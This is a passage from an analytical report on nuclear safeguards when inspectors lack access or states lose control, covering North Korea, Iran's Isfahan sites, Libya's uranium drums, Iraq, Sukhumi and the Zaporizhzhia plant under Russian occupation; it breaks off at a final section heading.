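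Plutonium is easier to estimate because it comes from reactors that outsiders can watch, but the estimate still depends on a guess about the reactor's power. A reactor like the old one at Yongbyon makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. Running for 300 days at 20 megawatts, it would make about 5.4 kg. At 10 megawatts it would make half as much, and outsiders can't reliably tell the two power levels apart by watching the cooling water.

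In 2010 Hecker estimated that North Korea had 24 to 42 kg of plutonium, enough for four to eight simple weapons. The high plutonium estimate is almost twice the low one, although inspectors had spent about ten years at the site.

Estimates of HEU vary more. In 2021 Hecker put the stock at 600 to 950 kg. In September 2025 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, spoke of up to 2,000 kg. At 90% enrichment, 600 kg would be about 22 significant quantities and 2,000 kg would be 72. Some of this gap comes from the more than four years of production between the two estimates. Much of the rest probably comes from different assumptions about how many centrifuges North Korea has and whether they all work. In Seoul, Grossi gave an estimate of "a few dozen warheads", and the evidence doesn't support a much more precise figure.

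### The tunnels at Isfahan

IAEA inspectors were in Iran's enrichment plants until days before the first bombs fell, so the agency knows the layout of the main sites and what they held. It lacked this advantage in North Korea. Satellites have shown the damage well. In March 2026 the IAEA saw wrecked entrance buildings at Natanz, and later identified a damaged structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor.

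In its report of 27 February 2026, the IAEA confirmed for the first time that Iran had kept uranium enriched to up to 20% and 60% in the tunnel complex at Isfahan, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). Grossi had mentioned renewed movement near the stockpile the previous October, according to AP's *IAEA chief says Iran isn't actively enriching uranium but movement detected* (2025). By February the IAEA was seeing regular vehicle traffic around the tunnel entrance, and it asked to check the inventory inside. Iran replied that the complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" but did not explain the traffic.

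The traffic may have been crews clearing the entrances or strengthening them against the next raid, guards changing shifts, or workers taking uranium out. One or two lorries could carry all of the 60% material in cylinders, and a covered lorry looks the same from above whatever its load. Grossi said in March that a significant amount of the material was probably still in the tunnels. That was a reasonable judgement, but it relied on where the uranium had been before the war and on the lack of any sign of a large removal.

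### A plant without an address

The IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it still did not know the exact location of the Isfahan enrichment plant Iran had declared just before the bombing, or whether the plant held nuclear material, according to CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran International reported that the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington think tank, cited the IAEA in September 2025 as placing the plant at the site of the Nuclear Reactors Fuel Company. Diplomats believe it is in the tunnels. Both could be right, because the IAEA treats parts of the tunnel complex as belonging to four other declared facilities at Isfahan. But a senior diplomat told Reuters in November that the plant's location was still unknown.

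The Isfahan case is more troubling than the one at Yongbyon in 2010, when nobody outside North Korea knew there was a hall to find. The IAEA knows that the Isfahan plant exists, or at least that Iran was setting it up, and which city to search, but it has not found the plant in almost 18 months of looking at pictures. Iran's statement that bombs hit the plant doesn't help much, since a raid that closes a tunnel entrance may leave the machines inside untouched.

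### No sign of rebuilding

On 27 October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that since June 2025 the IAEA had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the damaged facilities. NDTV's *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites* (2026) reports that Tulsi Gabbard, the former US Director of National Intelligence, had written earlier in the year that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability. Her agreement lends Grossi's statement some support because she had access to secret sources as well as commercial images.

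This is good evidence that Iran has not restored its large enrichment plants. To do so, it would have to repair power supplies, clear wreckage and bring in thousands of machines at sites that satellites photograph constantly. That work would be difficult to hide for 16 months.

The statement doesn't mean the sites were inactive. In February the IAEA had seen activity at Natanz and Fordow whose purpose it could not confirm. Presumably none of it looked like repair, though work inside an underground hall may not be visible from above.

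Grossi's statement also does not cover buildings that nobody bombed. At the spacing Hecker saw in Yongbyon, a cascade of 174 centrifuges, the size Iran used at Fordow, would take up 105 to 130 square metres, at most half a tennis court. Iran could install one in an ordinary warehouse, with some extra room for pumps and cylinders, and the statement would still be true. Europa Press' *El OIEA no ve indicios de que Irán haya reconstruido todavía* (2026) reported that he told the Council in the same speech that "nothing replaces access".

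Satellite images can often show whether a building is in use, and warm water from a reactor shows that it is running. They cannot show how much uranium a building holds or how enriched it is. Even up close, a cylinder of uranium enriched to 60% looks much like one enriched to 5%. To measure the amount and enrichment, an inspector would have to weigh the cylinder and test a sample, and in Iran would first have to locate the cylinder.

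## Nuclear material when the state loses control: Libya and similar cases

Iran and North Korea have shut inspectors out, but each has a government that knows roughly what nuclear material it holds and could report it. In Libya after 2011, rival governments and armies fought over the country while more than 2,000 tonnes of uranium concentrate was stored in drums in the desert south. When inspectors reached a store there in March 2023, they found ten drums missing. An eastern militia said two days later that it had found them. The episode did little harm, mainly because Libya's highly enriched uranium had left the country before the civil war began.

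### What the state is supposed to do

Libya's safeguards agreement with the IAEA requires the country to keep its own system of accounting for and controlling nuclear material. Someone in the country therefore has to count and guard the drums of material, send reports, answer letters and unlock the stores for inspectors. If nobody does, inspectors who can reach a store can still compare its contents with the last list they verified, but nobody will tell them what has been moved since then.

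Many states account for nuclear material poorly even in peacetime. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024), some had still not set up the accounting systems that their agreements require. Some national authorities lacked legal powers, money or technical skill, or were not independent of the plants they oversaw. Even so, the IAEA concluded that declared material had remained in peaceful activities that year in Afghanistan, Libya, Sudan, Syria and Yemen.

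Yemen has a safeguards arrangement meant for countries with little or no nuclear activity, and the old version it signed suspends the IAEA's right to make verification visits. The agency has said it can no longer draw conclusions for countries that keep this version. Libya was a harder case because it had a large stock of nuclear material to check.

### What left Libya and what stayed

When Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003, it had ordered 10,000 advanced centrifuges from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The IAEA reported in 2008 that the parts that had arrived included no rotors. Libya also had documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon. The United States flew about 25 tonnes of components and documents out of the country, according to The Conversation.

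The HEU was at Tajura, near Tripoli, where the Soviet Union had built a research reactor. Russia took back the unused fuel in 2004. In November 2009, Libya halted the last shipment, 5.2 kg of HEU in spent fuel, in a quarrel with Washington. The loaded casks stood lightly guarded at Tajura for about a month before a Russian aircraft collected them in December. The uprising against Muammar Gaddafi began 14 months later. The reactor had switched to low-enriched fuel in 2006, so the 2009 shipment was the last of Libya's HEU but not, as The Conversation describes it, the last of its enriched uranium.

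The uranium ore concentrate, a powder milled from ore and often called yellowcake, stayed in Libya. The country had imported 2,263 tonnes of it from Niger between 1978 and 1981 and kept it at Sabha, about 660 km from Tripoli. Inspectors went there in July 2004, and laboratory tests later confirmed that the type and amount of material in the drums matched Libya's declaration. The Conversation puts the store at about 6,400 barrels, under the control of an army battalion. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, explained that flying it all out would have been very expensive, and that Libyans had reason to keep it until the price of uranium rose.

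The rules for concentrate are also light. A comprehensive safeguards agreement applies its full procedures only once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Before then, the state's main duty is to report imports and exports. The Additional Protocol, in force in Libya since 2006, partly fills this gap by requiring states to declare large holdings and let inspectors visit them.

### Ten drums

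Inspectors postponed a visit to the site planned for 2022 because of the security situation, and reached it on 14 March 2023. The next day Grossi told member states that ten drums containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium were not where Libya had declared them to be, according to TRT World. He did not name the site. The government did not control it, and reaching it required "complex logistics", according to Daily Sabah's *2.5 tons of uranium missing from Libyan site*.

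On 16 March the Libyan National Army said it had the drums. The army is Khalifa Haftar's eastern force, which was at war with western Libyan forces until 2020. Its spokesman, Khaled al-Mahjoub, said the drums had been lying barely 5 km from the store. He suggested that a Chadian armed group had taken them for weapons or ammunition and then abandoned them.

The accounts conflict on how many drums there were and where they were found. Mahjoub spoke of ten drums, but his video showed a man counting 18. TRT World's *Haftar's militia claims it found uranium reported missing by IAEA in Libya* gives 18 as the total stored at the site, which is hard to reconcile with 6,400. DW placed the find near the border with Chad, but a spot 5 km from a store at Sabha would be hundreds of kilometres from that border.

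Inspectors returned on 21 March and saw that drums missing a week earlier had been brought back and left near the store. They confirmed that the drums contained uranium concentrate and watched workers put them back inside. Only "a relatively small amount" was still unaccounted for, according to The New Arab's *IAEA confirms almost all missing uranium in Libya now accounted for*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Says Missing Libya Uranium Found* reported that the IAEA saw no immediate radiation risk and was still investigating.

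The IAEA confirmed where the drums were and what was in them, but not who had taken them, when, or why. Haftar's forces may have found them quickly because someone already knew where to look, or because drums dumped in open country 5 km away are not hard to find in a search. Mahjoub's explanation is at least plausible, because a thief who wanted uranium is unlikely to have left it there.

### How much the concentrate matters

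The missing 2.5 tonnes was a quarter of a significant quantity, which for natural uranium is 10 tonnes. It contained about 18 kg of U-235, mixed with well over a hundred times as much U-238. To use it in a bomb, someone would have had to purify it, convert it to gas and enrich it. An efficient enrichment plant could have made about 14 kg of weapons-grade uranium from it, roughly half a significant quantity of HEU. That would take about 650 centrifuges like Iran's IR-6 running for a year, and no Libyan militia had such equipment.

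Uranium concentrate is also not much use in a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material, because it gives off little radiation. Its dust is still poisonous if people swallow or breathe it.

The main concern is that the buyer could be a government running a secret centrifuge plant, which would need uranium that doesn't appear in its accounts. Ten drums would provide little, but 6,400 drums, at 250 kg of uranium each, would hold about 1,600 tonnes, or 160 significant quantities.

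### Tuwaitha, 2003

Looters did far more damage at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear centre, in April 2003, after the government fell to the US-led invasion. According to the IAEA (2003), the site's Location C store held 500 tonnes of natural uranium and 1.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, which had been under seal since 1991. Iraq's highly enriched uranium had left the country after the 1991 war.

The IAEA asked to go back, but in early May its spokeswoman said that a letter to Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, had drawn no response, according to MEED's *IAEA fears radioactive material looted in Iraq* (2003). The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) argued for an immediate visit, citing a precedent from June 1999, when inspectors worked at the Vinca nuclear site in Yugoslavia during the war there. The United States eventually agreed to a visit by seven inspectors. It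 confined them to the one store, sent troops with them everywhere and called the visit a one-time event, according to The Washington Times (2003). The Pentagon did not want to set a precedent for UN weapons inspections under the occupation.

The inspectors worked there from 7 to 23 June. In one building they found seals gone, containers missing or emptied, and uranium compounds spread over much of the floor. They collected the material and repacked it by type as far as they could, to compare it with the inventory they had verified in December 2002. Many of the missing containers also turned up. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Safeguards Agreement* (2003) estimated that at least 10 kg of uranium compounds could have been dispersed. It gave the example of a few grams left in each of about 200 emptied containers, but that would explain only about a kilogram, so the 10 kg figure is best read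 as a rough guess. Even 10 kg is about a thousandth of a significant quantity.

The outcome was good for the uranium but much worse for the other material at Tuwaitha, which included strong radioactive sources in a separate building. These sources do not count as nuclear material under safeguards, and according to OODA Loop (2003), the IAEA had no information about what had happened to them. Greenpeace found radiation 10,000 times above background in one nearby home, which points to a medical or industrial source more than to yellowcake. Oppenheimer (2003) wrote in *Iraq* that villagers were already suffering from radiation sickness, which natural uranium would be very unlikely to cause.

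### Mosul and Sukhumi

In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, in northern Iraq. A month later Iraq's ambassador to the UN wrote to the Secretary-General that armed groups had seized nearly 40 kg of uranium compounds kept at Mosul University for research. The IAEA said within days that it believed the material was low-grade and posed no significant safety, security or proliferation risk. If it was natural uranium, 40 kg would contain less than 0.3 kg of U-235.

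The IAEA could not send inspectors to ask Islamic State for access. It could still offer reassurance because the Iraqi government had told it what material was there and the quantity was very small. As at Tuwaitha, the more dangerous items were not in the uranium accounts. Mosul had radiotherapy machines containing cobalt-60, a powerful radiation source. Iraqi officials found the machines still in storage after the army retook the city in 2017.

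The worst outcome was in Sukhumi, the capital of Abkhazia, which broke away from Georgia in a war in 1992 and 1993. The city's physics institute had worked for the Soviet nuclear programme and held uranium enriched to about 90%. When Russian specialists finally got into the building in December 1997, they found it abandoned and the uranium gone. Nobody has publicly accounted for the uranium since.

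The amount of HEU lost is uncertain. A 1992 inventory lists about 655 grams, while other accounts give up to 2 kg. Inspectors had no verified figure, because the institute had belonged to a nuclear-weapon state and Georgia's safeguards agreement came into force only in 2003. The lost HEU contained at most about 1.8 kg of U-235, a tenth of the amount in the Libyan drums. It is still by far the more serious loss, because a bomb-maker could use it without enriching it further.

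### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | HEU still there when control broke down | Who controlled access | Inventory known beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2023 | No | Haftar's forces, who let inspectors in | Yes, IAEA-verified | Nearly all recovered |
| Tuwaitha, 2003 | No | US forces, who allowed one visit | Yes, IAEA-verified | Nearly all recovered |
| Mosul, 2014 | No | Islamic State | Yes, from the Iraqi government | About 40 kg seized |
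| Sukhumi, 1990s | Yes | Abkhaz authorities | Only roughly | HEU lost |

Losses were much easier to establish where there was a good inventory of the material. At Tuwaitha, the inventory allowed seven people with shovels and scales to conclude after two weeks that almost nothing was missing. The amount lost at Sukhumi is still uncertain and could be 655 grams or three times that.

How soon inspectors could check the material depended mostly on whether the force controlling the area would cooperate. Inspectors had waited since 2022 for their first visit to the Libyan store, but they returned within a week once Haftar's forces had drums to show them. His forces may have wanted to look like a responsible authority. An armed group can have its own reasons to cooperate, but Islamic State had none, and the IAEA can't count on such cooperation.

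Libya's best protection was the removal of its HEU in peacetime, when there was still a government to approve the shipment and a working airport. If the missing drums had held HEU, a list and a cooperative militia would have offered little reassurance. Georgia also shows the value of removing material while the government still controls the site. In 1998, American and British teams flew about 5 kg of HEU to Scotland from a reactor near Tbilisi, in government-held territory. By then, the material in Sukhumi, which the government did not control, had already disappeared.

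Removal could have gone further in Libya. In 2008 Iraq sold 550 tonnes of yellowcake from Tuwaitha to a Canadian company, and the US military moved it out by air and sea. Libya's stock was about four times as large, so cost was an obstacle, but a sale would have paid for some of the transport. Uranium prices have since risen considerably. Niger's military government holds 1,000 tonnes of concentrate that it seized from a French-operated mine, and Investing News Network's *Niger's Seized Uranium Remains in Geopolitical Limbo* values it at about $240 million. The concentrate is stored at an airbase in the capital, and Islamic State fighters attacked the base in January 2026.

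The harder problem is getting a government to agree to give up material that it may see as useful, and Libya's example does not encourage rulers to do so. In 2011, as NATO bombed Gaddafi's forces, North Korea's foreign ministry called Libya's nuclear disarmament a trick to make the country defenceless. Removal also protects only against the material that exists at the time. Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia in 2015 under its nuclear deal, but it kept its enrichment plants and used them to build up the stockpile that inspectors can no longer find.

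## Which safeguards agreement applies to a seized nuclear plant

Russian forces took control of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in south-eastern Ukraine on 4 March 2022, and Russia has claimed ownership of it since October 2022. Ukraine's safeguards agreement with the IAEA covers all of its nuclear material. Russia, as a nuclear-weapon state, has only a voluntary offer agreement. The IAEA applies Ukraine's agreement at the plant, and in September 2025 it reported no sign of a proliferation problem in Ukraine. But its inspectors can work at Zaporizhzhia only while Russia lets them in.

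### What would change if the plant were Russian

Zaporizhzhia is the largest nuclear power plant in Europe, with six reactors, a store for fresh fuel and a large dry store for spent fuel. It is one of four power plant sites in Ukraine under safeguards. Ukraine joined the NPT in December 1994 and has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since January 1998 and an Additional Protocol since January 2006, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (2025).

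If the plant counted as Russian, these inspections would no longer be mandatory. Russia could leave the plant off its list, or add it and withdraw it later. Even if Russia listed the plant, the IAEA might not select it, because checking power-reactor fuel in a country with thousands of warheads would be a poor use of its inspectors.

The immediate proliferation danger is small. Arms Control Wonk's *ZNPP*, published soon after Russia announced the annexation, points out that the plant has no weapons-usable material and that Russia has plenty of its own. The spent fuel does contain plutonium, very roughly 4 kg per assembly, so two assemblies hold about one significant quantity. But Russia would gain nothing by extracting it.

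If capturing a plant were enough to end inspections there, it would set a worrying precedent, because a nuclear-weapon state could remove another country's material from safeguards by force. It would also leave a large gap in the IAEA's safeguards conclusion for Ukraine, because that conclusion has to cover the whole country.

### The decree and the resolutions

President Vladimir Putin announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions on 30 September 2022, after referendums held under occupation. On 5 October he signed a decree ordering his government to take the Zaporizhzhia plant into federal ownership, and Russia set up a new company to run it. Ukraine rejected the decree.

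The UN General Assembly declared on 12 October that the annexation had no validity, and the IAEA says in its reports that it complies with that resolution. On 17 November the IAEA's Board said it did not recognise Russia's attempts to take ownership of the plant, according to the IAEA (2023).

The IAEA's General Conference, in which all member states can vote, addressed safeguards more directly. In September 2023 it called for Ukraine to regain full control of the plant, partly so that the IAEA could inspect it under Ukraine's agreement and Additional Protocol. A year later it asked Russia to give the IAEA unrestricted access until Russia returned the plant. The second request was a practical concession, because the members regard the plant as Ukrainian but Russia controlled access to it.

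The resolutions have broad but not overwhelming support. In September 2025, 62 countries voted for the latest one, 7 voted against and 46 abstained. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Ukraine (2025) called this an absolute majority, which is true of the countries that took part (54%), but 62 is only about a third of the IAEA's members.

Russia has not changed its position. In June 2025 the plant told the IAEA that Russia's nuclear regulator would carry out pre-licensing inspections of Units 1 and 2, whose Ukrainian operating licences were due to expire in December 2025 and February 2026. In September 2026 the *EU Statement on Agenda item 7* (2026) still demanded that Russia hand the plant to "its rightful owner" and give the IAEA unrestricted access.

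### Accounting without control of the site

An occupying army can break the chain of reporting at its first step, the plant's own records.

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russian forces took the Chornobyl site, Ukraine sent the IAEA a special report saying that it had "lost control over nuclear material" there. It sent another about Zaporizhzhia on 4 March, the day of the seizure, and a third in July about three smaller locations in the south-east. Iran, which has the same duty to report, had still filed no such report more than eight months after the attacks on its plants.

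In September 2022, the IAEA told its members that Ukraine's regulator was nevertheless still sending accounting reports on transfers of nuclear material at Zaporizhzhia (IAEA, 2022). It could do so because Ukrainian staff still operated the plant under Russian guard. The arrangement became more fragile after the decree, when Russia pressed staff to sign contracts with its new company. In its September 2025 report, the IAEA does not explain who now supplies the plant's figures.

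The IAEA also has its own data from cameras, seals and radiation monitors at the plant, which transmit to Vienna, and it uses satellite images to prepare its visits. The accounting is simpler than at an enrichment plant because fuel assemblies can be counted one by one. By September 2025 the reactors had generated no electricity for three years, so there had been little need to move fuel.

Inspectors need the cooperation of both sides. Ukraine accepts them under its agreement, but the Ukrainian officials who normally accompany them cannot safely enter the site, so the inspectors have to rely on the Russian-controlled management for access. They usually travel with the IAEA team that monitors safety at the plant. The agency schedules inspectors for when an inventory check is due, and sends separate safeguards missions for work the team cannot do, such as installing equipment.

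The first inventory check at Zaporizhzhia under occupation was late. The IAEA normally counts the nuclear material at a power plant every 12 months and allows at most 14 months between counts. The operator had refuelled two reactors and left them open, because inspectors must check a core's contents before the operator closes it. Both checks were overdue by mid-July 2022.

Fighting made the journey dangerous, but the dispute over the plant's status also helped prevent an IAEA visit. That June, Ukraine rejected a visit and Russia was lukewarm about one, according to Bellona's *Germany wants independence from Russian nuclear fuel, using Rosatom as a bridge*. Ukraine's nuclear operator, Energoatom, feared that a visit would make the occupation look legitimate. The fear was understandable, but keeping the IAEA away also weakened Ukraine's own safeguards record.

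An IAEA team finally reached the plant on 1 September. Inspectors verified the material at the two open reactors and checked the spent-fuel cask seals, which they cannot read from Vienna. The IAEA then said that the reactors could restart "if the Ukrainian authorities so decide", although those authorities did not control the plant. It left an internal review to determine how the delay would affect its annual conclusion for Ukraine.

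In April 2022 the IAEA said it had found no indication that declared material in Ukraine had been diverted, or of anything else that would raise a proliferation concern. In September 2022 and September 2025, it said only that it had found no indication of anything that would raise a proliferation concern. The change probably means little, because a known diversion would raise such a concern. But finding no indication of a problem is weaker than verifying that all the material is there. In its September 2025 report, the IAEA also said that inspectors had completed inventory checks that summer at "a number of facilities", which it did not name.

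### The data losses of 2022

In 2022 the IAEA lost the remote monitoring data from both occupied sites.

| Site | Connection lost | Connection restored |
|---|---|---|
| Chornobyl | 27 February | Gradually from late April, fully by 11 May |
| Zaporizhzhia | 30 May | 12 June |
| Zaporizhzhia | 25 June | 1 July |

The gap in data from Chornobyl was the most serious. Russian forces left at the end of March, but data transmission did not resume when the Ukrainian authorities returned. Inspectors arrived on 26 April and verified the nuclear material over two days, which re-established continuity of knowledge. Technicians repaired the monitoring systems and added a satellite link, and full transmission had resumed by 11 May, according to Republic World (2022). That summer the IAEA lost data again, this time from two of the site's facilities, Nuclear Engineering International reported.

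The cameras at Zaporizhzhia kept recording during the first gap, and the IAEA later recovered the images. Grossi pointed out at the time that the IAEA still needed inspectors at the plant for checks that could not be done with cameras.

The IAEA said that it and the Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, had restored the connection together after the second gap. But Energoatom said it had done so through its "own efforts", according to Power Technology. By both accounts, Ukrainian engineers were helping to keep IAEA equipment online in a plant that Russian soldiers held.

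The IAEA attributed the interruptions to failures of local telephone and internet services. By September 2022 it had been unable to install a backup satellite link at Zaporizhzhia, so the plant remained vulnerable to another failure. The connection has since become more reliable, and between June and August 2025 all the data collected at Ukrainian sites reached Vienna.

### Crimea

Russia had been much less cooperative over nuclear material it seized earlier. After annexing Crimea in March 2014, it took control of the material at a small research reactor at Sevastopol's nuclear university and ended routine IAEA inspections there. Ukraine objected and continued to claim the reactor. According to Arms Control Wonk, the IAEA tried to gain some confidence that the material was still in peaceful use, partly by discreetly using information from Russian sources. The Board did not penalize Russia.

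The IAEA did not accept that Ukraine's agreement had stopped applying. In a footnote to its April 2022 report, it said that in recent years it had been unable to verify material that was "subject to safeguards" under Ukraine's agreement but no longer under Ukraine's control. The footnote does not name Crimea, but the description fits the Sevastopol reactor. Ukraine's agreement therefore seems to have formally remained in force in Crimea without giving inspectors any access.

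Arms Control Wonk expected Russia to do the same at Zaporizhzhia, but Russia had not done so by September 2025. Zaporizhzhia is a far larger site close to the front line, and Russia may have decided that a visible IAEA presence helps it look like a responsible operator. Russia would also have found it harder to keep the matter quiet, because four of the reactors at Zaporizhzhia use fuel that the US company Westinghouse made in Sweden, whereas the nuclear material in Crimea was apparently all of Soviet or Russian origin.

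A 1998 agreement with the United States requires Ukraine to keep American-supplied fuel under IAEA safeguards. If the IAEA stops applying them, the two governments must immediately arrange an equivalent assurance, which would be difficult at Zaporizhzhia without Russia's help. One of the agreement's negotiators told Arms Control Wonk that Washington would avoid any solution that seemed to validate the occupation.

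### Whose agreement applies

Russia's legal argument is coherent if one accepts the annexation. Moscow holds that the people of the region voted to join Russia and that the plant is now Russian property. When territory lawfully passes from one country to another, the old country's treaties generally stop applying there and the new country's begin to. Ukraine's safeguards agreement would then no longer apply in Zaporizhzhia. Arms Control Wonk infers that Russia takes this view.

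The argument fails because the transfer was unlawful. A state cannot acquire territory by force, even if its occupying army organises a vote. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, the main code on occupation, an occupier may administer the enemy state's public property and use what it produces, but does not become its owner. Russia may therefore have temporary authority over the plant, and the duties that come with it, but the decree could not make Russia the owner.

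The text of the safeguards agreement also favours Ukraine. The agreement covers nuclear material within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. Any one of these is enough, so the material at Zaporizhzhia remains covered as long as the plant is on Ukrainian territory.

Ukraine's case is weaker when it comes to carrying out the agreement, most of which is written for a state that can do what it promises. Ukraine must maintain an accounting system and let inspectors into a plant whose gates Russian soldiers guard. It can plead force majeure for what it cannot do, and its plea is much stronger than Iran's because another army holds the site. That plea excuses Ukraine but does not give inspectors access.

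Russia never signed Ukraine's safeguards agreement, so the IAEA cannot accuse Russia of non-compliance with it. Russia is arguably still obliged to let safeguards continue, because the Hague Regulations require an occupier to respect the laws already in force unless absolutely prevented, and Ukraine's constitution makes ratified treaties part of national law. However, the IAEA has no power to enforce the law of occupation.

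The safeguards system has a gap when a nuclear-weapon state seizes a plant. If a non-nuclear-weapon state such as Belarus had seized this one, its own comprehensive agreement would have covered the material as soon as it took control. Russia's voluntary-offer agreement does not automatically cover material that Russia seizes. The IAI, an Italian research institute, argued in 2026 that existing bans on attacking nuclear facilities were written without fully anticipating that an occupier might use a plant as a strategic asset. The drafters of INFCIRC/153 don't seem to have anticipated an occupation by a nuclear-weapon state either.

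### What a peace settlement could change

If Russia returned the plant, Ukraine's agreement would continue to apply. The IAEA would want a full inventory, and Ukraine's regulator would resume its work on site. RUSI's *Peace Negotiations and Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant* argues that any settlement must take the plant out of Russian control, mainly because of the radiation risk. An article in Nuclear Engineering International predicted that Russia would never negotiate over the plant, and reported that Igor Yushkov, a Russian energy analyst, had said Russia would not bargain over its territories.

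A ceasefire that left Russia in control of the plant without recognising its claim would change little legally. Ukraine's safeguards agreement would still apply, and the IAEA would still need Russia's permission to enter. If Russia restarted the reactors, inspectors would have to be present for each refuelling, so refusing them access would harm safeguards more than it does while the plant is idle.

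If Ukraine formally gave up the territory, its safeguards agreement would probably stop applying to the plant. The nearest equivalent in INFCIRC/153 is an export. The IAEA ends safeguards under the exporter's agreement once the importing state takes responsibility for the material, and it can measure and seal the material before it leaves. A similar check at Zaporizhzhia would let Ukraine close its accounts for the plant's nuclear material. After that, inspections would depend on Russia's voluntary offer, unless the settlement required more, such as a separate agreement for the plant that Russia could not cancel on its own.

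A settlement could also separate ownership of the plant from its operation. A US draft peace plan of November 2025 proposed restarting the plant under IAEA supervision and splitting its electricity equally between Russia and Ukraine. Supervision alone would not settle which safeguards agreement applied. If the plant remained on Ukrainian territory, Ukraine's agreement would cover it whoever ran the reactors, but the settlement would need to specify who kept the nuclear material accounts and who had to admit inspectors.

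Grossi said in March 2025 that the IAEA was ready to support any agreement on the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA will support Zaporizhzhia, whatever agreement is reached* (2025). But the agency would have much less freedom if other powers accepted Russia's claim and Ukraine did not. To treat the plant as Russian, the IAEA would have to abandon the UN resolution it says it complies with and act against its own Board.

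## What the IAEA mission at Zaporizhzhia does and cannot do

Besides sending inspectors to check nuclear material, the IAEA has kept a small safety team at Zaporizhzhia since September 2022. The team watches for and reports anything that could lead to a nuclear accident. It can't stop the fighting or repair power lines, but IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi acts as an intermediary between the two sides to negotiate short ceasefires for repairs. He had arranged eight by October 2026. The repairs have seldom lasted long, and the plant lost all outside power 17 times between January and November 2026.

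### The team and its journey

Grossi led the first group across the front line on 1 September 2022 and left two experts at the plant. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, the agency keeps staff there to help reduce the risk of an accident. Safety experts check, for example, whether the pumps in the spent fuel pool work, whereas safeguards inspectors check whether all the fuel is still in the pool. No safeguards agreement entitles the IAEA to station safety experts at a plant, so in practice the mission needs Ukraine's agreement and Russia's permission.

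Much of the IAEA team's work is routine. In one week of April 2026, the team watched a test of an emergency generator and visited the containment and safety rooms of two reactors, according to the agency's *Update 348* (2026). The team also meets the plant's managers, logs explosions and gunfire, and checks that the cooling ponds are not freezing in winter.

The 37th team, made up of four specialists, started work in November 2026, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. A new team has therefore arrived about every six weeks on average. The IAEA also keeps staff at Ukraine's three other nuclear power plants and at Chornobyl. By the end of August 2025, 176 people had served a total of 474 person-months at the five sites, an average of about 13 people on duty at a time over three years.

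Getting to Zaporizhzhia is dangerous. Early teams drove from Ukrainian-held territory and crossed the front line. In December 2024 a drone badly damaged an IAEA vehicle during a changeover, though nobody was hurt. Fighting then kept one team at the plant weeks longer than planned, and in March 2025 its replacements arrived through Russian-held territory for the first time. Ukraine protested that this route violated its sovereignty.

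Changeovers ran late again that summer. Grossi discussed the delays in Kaliningrad with Alexei Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The plant's management said the Russian defence ministry, National Guard and interior ministry had provided security for the November 2026 changeover.

### Seven pillars and five principles

The team judges conditions at the plant against two lists. Grossi presented the first, the seven pillars, to the Board on 2 March 2022, two days before Russian forces took the plant. The pillars apply to any nuclear site in a war, and require:

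1. physically intact reactors, fuel pools and waste stores;
2. safety and security systems that work at all times;
3. staff who can do their jobs and make decisions "free of undue pressure";
4. a secure supply of electricity from the grid;
5. uninterrupted transport and deliveries to and from the site;
6. working radiation monitoring and emergency arrangements;
7. reliable communication with the regulator and others.

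Most of these are things a plant needs in peacetime too. The five principles, which Grossi presented to the UN Security Council on 30 May 2023, apply only to Zaporizhzhia and are mainly about what armed forces must not do:

1. Nobody should attack the plant or launch an attack from it.
2. Nobody should use it to store heavy weapons, or as a base for soldiers who could attack from it.
3. Nobody should put its outside power at risk, and all efforts should go into keeping that power available.
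4. Everyone should protect equipment essential to safety from attack and sabotage.
5. Nobody should do anything that undermines the other four.

Neither list is a treaty. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly called on all parties to the conflict to follow both, but its resolutions do not bind them. According to the IAEA, Grossi told the Board in January 2026 that both lists had wide support, including from the countries fighting the war. The two governments can easily support the rules, because each can accuse the other of breaking them.

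Conditions at the plant have fallen well short of both lists. The IAEA found that the war had fully or partly compromised six of the seven pillars between June and August 2025. Compliance with the second principle, which bars using the plant as a base for attacks, is hard to assess. The team reported Russian troops and military equipment at the site, but soldiers who only guard the plant do not necessarily break that rule. To judge compliance, the team would have to see what weapons are there and where, and Russia restricts its access.

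### Why an idle plant needs electricity

All six reactors are in cold shutdown, which means the chain reaction has stopped and the coolant is below its normal boiling point. The fuel still gives off heat as its radioactive atoms decay. The reactors have not generated electricity for more than four years, and a standard formula for decay heat gives a few hundred kilowatts per reactor after that long, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 3,000 or so megawatts of heat each produced at full power.

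Electric pumps carry this heat away from the reactors and the spent fuel pools. If the pumps stopped for good, the water would slowly warm up, boil and expose the fuel, which could then overheat and release radioactive material. Operators at Zaporizhzhia would have much longer to react than operators at Fukushima did in 2011, because three of Fukushima's reactors had been running until less than an hour before the tsunami cut their power.

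The plant also needs electricity for its instruments, lighting, heating and radiation monitors. *Zaporizhzhia reconnected to external power after 18 days* (World Nuclear News, 2026) cites the Ukrainian operator, Energoatom, as saying that the plant was drawing 11 megawatts on the evening of 7 September 2026. That is about 0.2% of the power its six reactors could generate, but the supply has to be continuous.

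### The loss of 25 November 2026

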